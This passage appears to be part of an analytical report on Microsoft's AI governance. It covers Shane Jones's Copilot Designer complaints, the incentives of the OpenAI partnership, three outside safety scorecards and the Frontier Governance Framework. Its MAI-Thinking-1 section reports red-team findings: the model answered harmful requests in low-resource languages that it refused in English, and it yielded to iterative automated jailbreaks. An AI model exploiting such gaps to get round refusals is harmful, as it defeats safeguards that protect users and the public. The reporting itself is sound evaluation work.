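Jones said the tool could produce sexualised and violent images of women, images of teenagers with assault rifles, and scenes of underage drinking and drug use. Some appeared when the prompt hadn't asked for them. He had spent three months urging Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards. When that failed, he asked for warnings on the product and a higher age rating for its Android app. He said Microsoft refused those requests too.

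Microsoft had answered an earlier version of the complaint in a January statement to GeekWire. It said it had directed Jones to OpenAI's reporting channels, passed on his feedback and investigated the matter itself. It also said the techniques he reported did not bypass the safety filters in any of its image generation products. Jones said Microsoft's legal department had told him to delete an open letter he had posted on LinkedIn calling on OpenAI to suspend DALL-E 3.

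After the March letters, Microsoft pointed to its internal channels for reporting concerns and said it appreciated employees' efforts to test its technology. Within days, CNBC found that Copilot had begun blocking several of the prompts Jones had highlighted, including "pro choice". Microsoft said it was continuously adjusting its controls.

Microsoft and Jones may partly disagree about what counts as a failure. In January, Microsoft addressed whether a particular technique bypassed its filters. By March, Jones's main complaint was that the filters let too much through when nobody was trying to bypass them. Microsoft could be right about the technique and still have released a tool with poor safeguards. Its quick change to the blocked prompts suggests that it saw room for improvement.

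Jones's account is evidence that the process missed a fault, or that Microsoft knew about the fault and accepted it, and that a persistent employee couldn't get the product withdrawn. He can't show that Microsoft overruled or skipped its reviewers, because he wasn't one of the product's official reviewers. The change came after a journalist published his examples.

### What the OpenAI partnership rewards now

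Much of this happened when Microsoft depended on OpenAI for its best models and had a large financial reason to sell them quickly. In January 2023, Brad Smith sent Microsoft's board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on a cumulative investment of $13 billion, as GeekWire reported from the Musk trial. Atkins (2026) reports in *Microsoft Exec Backed OpenAI Deal Amid Concerns, Jury Told* that Scott testified he had proposed investing in OpenAI to keep Microsoft competitive.

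Smith and Scott also lead the Responsible AI Council, so the executives at the top of the review structure had backed the deal whose products it was reviewing. This doesn't necessarily corrupt every decision, and a council whose members had no commercial authority would find it harder to make product teams obey. But an outsider should want more evidence of independence than Microsoft has published.

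The partnership loosened in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Microsoft then held about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit arm, a stake worth roughly $135 billion at the time, according to People Matters. The new terms let Microsoft pursue artificial general intelligence alone or with other partners, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. Microsoft had also been the only cloud provider selling OpenAI's models to other businesses for three years, but by May 2026 The Information described that exclusivity in the past tense. The Information put Microsoft's total revenue from OpenAI's technology and spending at more than $30 billion.

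It's unclear whether the joint safety board survived these changes. The companies' October 2025 announcement covers intellectual property, revenue and computing, but doesn't mention the board. Microsoft still sells OpenAI's models. It launched GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable model, on its Foundry platform around the start of September 2026, according to *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* (Constantin, 2026). Neither company appears to have said publicly whether the board reviewed that model. The board may still meet, or each company may now rely on its own process.

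Microsoft probably loses more money by holding back an OpenAI model now that it is no longer the only cloud seller. A customer who wanted GPT-4 from a big cloud provider used to have to wait for Microsoft, but may now be able to buy from a competitor the same day.

Selling many companies' models partly reduces the pressure on Microsoft to launch any one of them. It can delay a model more easily if it has good substitutes, which may be one reason it could hold back Grok 4. In September 2025, The Information ran a headline saying that Microsoft hoped Anthropic, another OpenAI rival, would solve its Copilot problems. A wider choice of suppliers makes it somewhat easier for reviewers to refuse a bad model, but it also gives Microsoft a reason to offer every popular one. When the developer has already released a model elsewhere, a refusal by Microsoft protects its own customers but doesn't keep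 the model off the market.

Microsoft is also under more competitive pressure than it was. The Information reported in May 2026 that GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, may have lost much of its early lead to Anthropic and the coding tool Cursor, and that Microsoft's leaders hoped to build competitive coding models in-house. In a lawsuit described in Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy*, shareholders allege that the company fell behind other AI developers while its leaders praised its products. The allegation is unproven, but it gives Microsoft a reason to release products sooner.

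When Microsoft builds a model itself, as it did with MAI-Thinking-1, no outside developer has tested it before Microsoft's reviewers do. The 2023 description of the joint board covered OpenAI's frontier models, and Microsoft has no obvious reason to let OpenAI, now also a competitor, veto Microsoft's models. The last people who can stop such a model before release may therefore be Microsoft's own reviewers, who work for the company that paid to train it.

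## How outside scorecards rate Microsoft, and why they differ

Microsoft's scores in three outside ratings of AI companies range from 3% to 73%. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that companies had kept promises to the US government, and gave Microsoft 73%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the wording of companies' policies on their most powerful models, and gave Microsoft 18%. AI Lab Watch, a website where Zach Stein-Perlman tracks what AI companies do to prevent catastrophes, gave Microsoft 3% as of July 2025.

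The raters disagree about Microsoft less than these numbers suggest, because some ratings are much harder to score well on than others. The best company scored 83% in the first rating, 34% in the second and 27% in the third. Among the five companies that appear in all three (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft), Microsoft ranks fourth on the White House promises and last on the other two.

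The raters all worked from public material and did not observe any of Microsoft's launch decisions. Their scores therefore mostly reflect what the company has disclosed or promised, and readers have to judge how much those disclosures and promises affect a launch.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, Microsoft and six other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing models and protecting them from theft. Wang and colleagues turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Microsoft met 22 of the 30 (73%), which put it fourth, behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The average was 53%.

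Microsoft lost the other eight points because the raters found too little evidence that it:

- had outside experts test its models, though it reported building the capacity for this;
- tested for every risk the White House listed, including models that copy themselves;
- shared non-public information about its own models with governments;
- ran a programme to detect insider threats;
- reported safety evaluations that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
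- reported on societal risks such as bias;
- empowered its trust and safety team;
- made a sustained effort to help the public understand AI, which no company managed.

The trust and safety indicator is the most relevant to launches. To pass, a company had to identify a trust and safety team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Google and Inflection passed, partly because their pre-launch processes included trust and safety assessments. The raters acknowledged Microsoft's Responsible AI Council but found no evidence that the company had empowered such a team. This seems slightly harsh, since the Office of Responsible AI was already running Sensitive Uses reviews. But the raters had some reason for doubt, because Microsoft hadn't clearly stated when the Office could refuse a launch.

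Wang and colleagues acknowledge their method's limits. They used only what companies published about themselves, and seven of the eight commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, so Microsoft may have lost points for work it did but didn't publish. Scores may also be too high, because the raters gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other behaviour contradicted it. They also excluded press reports, so Microsoft's admission about the India test couldn't count against it. The two people who scored each item initially agreed about 76% of the time.

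The 73% also mixes different parts of Microsoft's business, so it's hard to know which products it describes. For indicators about a specific model, the raters judged Phi-4, a small model Microsoft built itself, at a time when the company relied on OpenAI for its best models. But for the indicator on tools that identify AI-generated content, Microsoft earned its point with a checker for images from OpenAI's DALL-E.

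### The wording of the safety policy

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Microsoft and fifteen other companies promised to manage the most serious risks from advanced AI. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI compared the twelve policies companies had published as a result. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave less credit when a policy said a company "may" do something than when it said the company "will".

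Microsoft scored 7% for identifying risks, 13% for analysing them, 28% for treating them and 25% for governance. The four parts count equally and average 18%, which was also the median for the twelve companies. Microsoft's score for identifying risks tied for the lowest, while its score for treating them was the third highest. It did fairly well on protecting its models from theft, where its 49% was higher than the 40% that Anthropic and OpenAI each received.

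Some of the criteria cover powers that a governance process would need to stop a launch. One criterion is a clear commitment to halt development or deployment when safeguards fall short. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each scored 50% on this, and the other eight companies, including Microsoft, scored 25% or less. Stelling and colleagues found that most policies were unclear about who had the final say or a veto. They also looked for independent oversight, such as a dedicated executive risk officer. Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. The median score was zero, and Anthropic scored 75%.

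These questions are better than most for judging whether Microsoft can restrain itself, but the raters answered them entirely from the policy's text. A company could score well and still break its promises, or score badly because it never wrote down the careful work it does. As an example of a broken promise, the raters cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its policy to share evaluation results. They also gave credit for commitments regardless of quality, so a company could earn marks for a danger threshold that it had set far too high.

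The low scores are partly due to the benchmark, which the raters call aspirational because other industries took decades to develop these practices. But the raters also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times Microsoft's result, so Microsoft could have improved a lot by copying its competitors.

Microsoft revised its policy in February 2026, after all three ratings had closed. The new version would probably score higher on identifying risks, because it has a section on finding new dangers through methods such as open-ended red teaming and incident monitoring. The contents list of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), in force when Stelling and colleagues did their scoring, includes no such section.

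### AI Lab Watch's 3%

Stein-Perlman scored seven companies in seven categories, which he weighted by their importance for safety and by how informative he thought the criteria were. Microsoft got zero for preventing catastrophic misuse, preparing for extreme security threats and sharing information about risks. Its total came from the remaining four:

| Category | Weight | Microsoft's score | Points added |
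|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Assessing models for dangerous capabilities | 27% | 1% | 0.27 |
| Preventing models from deceiving their developers to gain power | 21% | 2% | 0.42 |
| Supporting safety research | 14% | 15% | 2.10 |
| Planning for dangerous capabilities | 6% | 1% | 0.06 |
| **Total** | | | **2.85** |

About three quarters of Microsoft's score therefore comes from support for safety research, which includes publishing its own work and helping researchers elsewhere. That support is useful, but Microsoft could gain or lose most of its score without changing any release. The 1% for assessing models is more relevant to whether governance constrains launches, because a company is unlikely to hold back a dangerous model if it hasn't tested for the danger. If Microsoft had matched Anthropic's 44% in that category, its total would have been about 14%.

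Stein-Perlman writes that the scores and weights are "largely judgment calls" and that he endorses the words more than the numbers. He says he worries about AI causing an existential catastrophe, and he chose the categories accordingly. A company could therefore fix every problem Shane Jones found in Copilot Designer and barely raise its score.

### How well these criteria fit Microsoft

A defender of Microsoft could object that the raters treat it as an AI lab when much of its business is selling other companies' models. The company that trains a model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is better placed to test it for dangerous capabilities during development. Microsoft mainly chooses whether to sell the model, when, and with what safeguards.

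I find no credit for those choices in the three scores.

Wang and colleagues, for example, could not have considered the Grok 4 delay because they stopped collecting evidence in 2024. Stein-Perlman's snapshot is from July 2025, when Microsoft was still testing the model. Stelling and colleagues read only policies.

Wang and colleagues accept part of this objection. They are sceptical of asking the same things of companies with such different businesses, and recommend tailoring commitments to each company or its place in the supply chain. For Microsoft, that could mean counting how often it delays or refuses a supplier's model. A broader transparency index wouldn't show whether a company holds models back when it should. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which Wang and colleagues based their method, scores developers on 100 disclosure indicators, and a company can disclose a great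 deal about a model it shouldn't have released.

The objection has limits. Microsoft chose to sign both the White House and Seoul commitments, so it is fair to check whether it kept them. It also now trains its own large models, and the questions about dangerous capabilities fit those models well.

### What the Frontier Governance Framework requires

For Microsoft's own models, comparing what the company promised with what it published about a model it released is a more direct test than any of the scores. The promises are in its revised policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). The framework covers frontier models that Microsoft develops and other companies' models that it substantially retrains. It doesn't appear to cover models that Microsoft only resells.

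Microsoft first screens a model using benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. It does this during and after pre-training, after later training, and again before deployment. If the model shows frontier-level ability, evaluators carry out a deeper assessment. They try to draw out everything the model can do, for instance by fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools, and then rate it low, medium, high or critical for each danger. The upper three levels are:

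| Danger | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Gives an expert some help with a known threat | Gives meaningful help to an expert with a novel threat, or to someone with a science education with a known one | Gives an expert meaningful help with a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a known threat much easier for a low-skilled person |
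| Cyberattacks | Partly automates simple attacks, such as phishing, for a low-skilled person | Gives a low-to-medium-skilled attacker meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks | Gives a low-skilled attacker meaningful help in exploiting major vulnerabilities, or lets well-resourced experts use new strategies against hardened targets |
| Autonomy | Completes software tasks that take a person a few hours, with help on complex errors | Completes several days' worth of general work, or most coding tasks at expert level | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the human cost |

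If a model is rated low or medium risk, Microsoft may release it under its ordinary responsible AI rules. A high or critical rating leads to further review and safeguards, after which evaluators test the model again. Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it can't reduce the risk sufficiently. The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Microsoft therefore specifies who can refuse a frontier model, which it doesn't do for ordinary products in its Responsible AI Standard.

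The rules leave those executives a lot of room. Microsoft doesn't define "meaningful" help, and it uses qualitative thresholds because it considers the science immature. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to replace thresholds of this kind with quantitative ones. Microsoft's evaluators may also consider how much a model adds to tools already available, so a competitor's release could make the same model look less risky. Microsoft added loss of human control and harmful manipulation to its list of dangers in 2026, but it hasn't yet set thresholds for either.

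Microsoft also promises to publish information about each model's capabilities, relevant evaluations and risk classification, except details that would be dangerous or commercially sensitive, and outsiders can check whether it publishes it.

### What Microsoft published about MAI-Thinking-1

MAI-Thinking-1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models, released it on 2 June 2026, initially to customers who requested early access. The public preview opened on 12 August, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026). Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives the same date for the model's arrival on the EU market.

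Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), describes fifteen rounds of internal testing, in which testers ran more than 2,170 scenarios to try to make the model break its rules. Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside vendors tested the model independently and found that it would answer some harmful requests in languages such as Yoruba, Burmese and Malay that it reliably refused in English. They also found it vulnerable to an automated attack that keeps refining a prompt until it works. The developers trained the model further on both problems and reported a large drop in its vulnerability to the automated attack.

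This is decent evidence that testing by people outside the development team changed the model. But as with MAI-Image-2, there is no sign that the developers resisted, so it is a weaker example of a constraint than Grok 4.

The report has much less on the dangers the Frontier Governance Framework is meant to catch. Microsoft AI wrote that structured evaluations of dangerous capabilities were "out of scope for this release". That statement is in the passage on independent testing, so Microsoft may have run such evaluations elsewhere. However, the surrounding account of its safety tests doesn't describe any.

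Microsoft AI tested whether the model refuses requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and reported better results than for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. But a refusal test can't measure how much the model could help someone who got past its refusals. In Microsoft AI's broader jailbreak tests, the most adaptive attacks succeeded about 27% of the time, roughly the same rate as for Sonnet 4.6.

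The shorter documents don't give a risk classification either. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* refers readers to the technical report for safety results and lists the acceptable use policy as information the provider "has not supplied". The catalogue page, Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), warns that the company hasn't evaluated the model for fully autonomous agents that act on untrusted content without oversight. The page also refers to a numbered section it doesn't contain, so there may be a longer document.

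Microsoft may not have broken its promise, because the framework may not have applied. Microsoft describes it as covering its "most advanced" models, but the specific rule requires Microsoft to screen models that fall under frontier AI laws, such as the EU's AI Act. That Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. MAI-Thinking-1 uses about 35 billion parameters at a time, and its base model was trained on 33.55 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 7 × 10²⁴ operations, or 70% of the threshold. The later reinforcement learning would add to this, perhaps enough to exceed the threshold.

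If the model stayed below the legal thresholds, Microsoft could release it without the framework's screening and still follow its own rules. If it crossed one, Microsoft should have screened it before release, and a deeper assessment should have followed if the screening showed frontier-level ability. Microsoft could clear this up by stating whether the framework applied and, if so, what the screening found. The answer will matter more as the model spreads. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* reports that Microsoft also planned to offer it through Fireworks AI, Baseten and OpenRouter, which are outside Microsoft's cloud platform.
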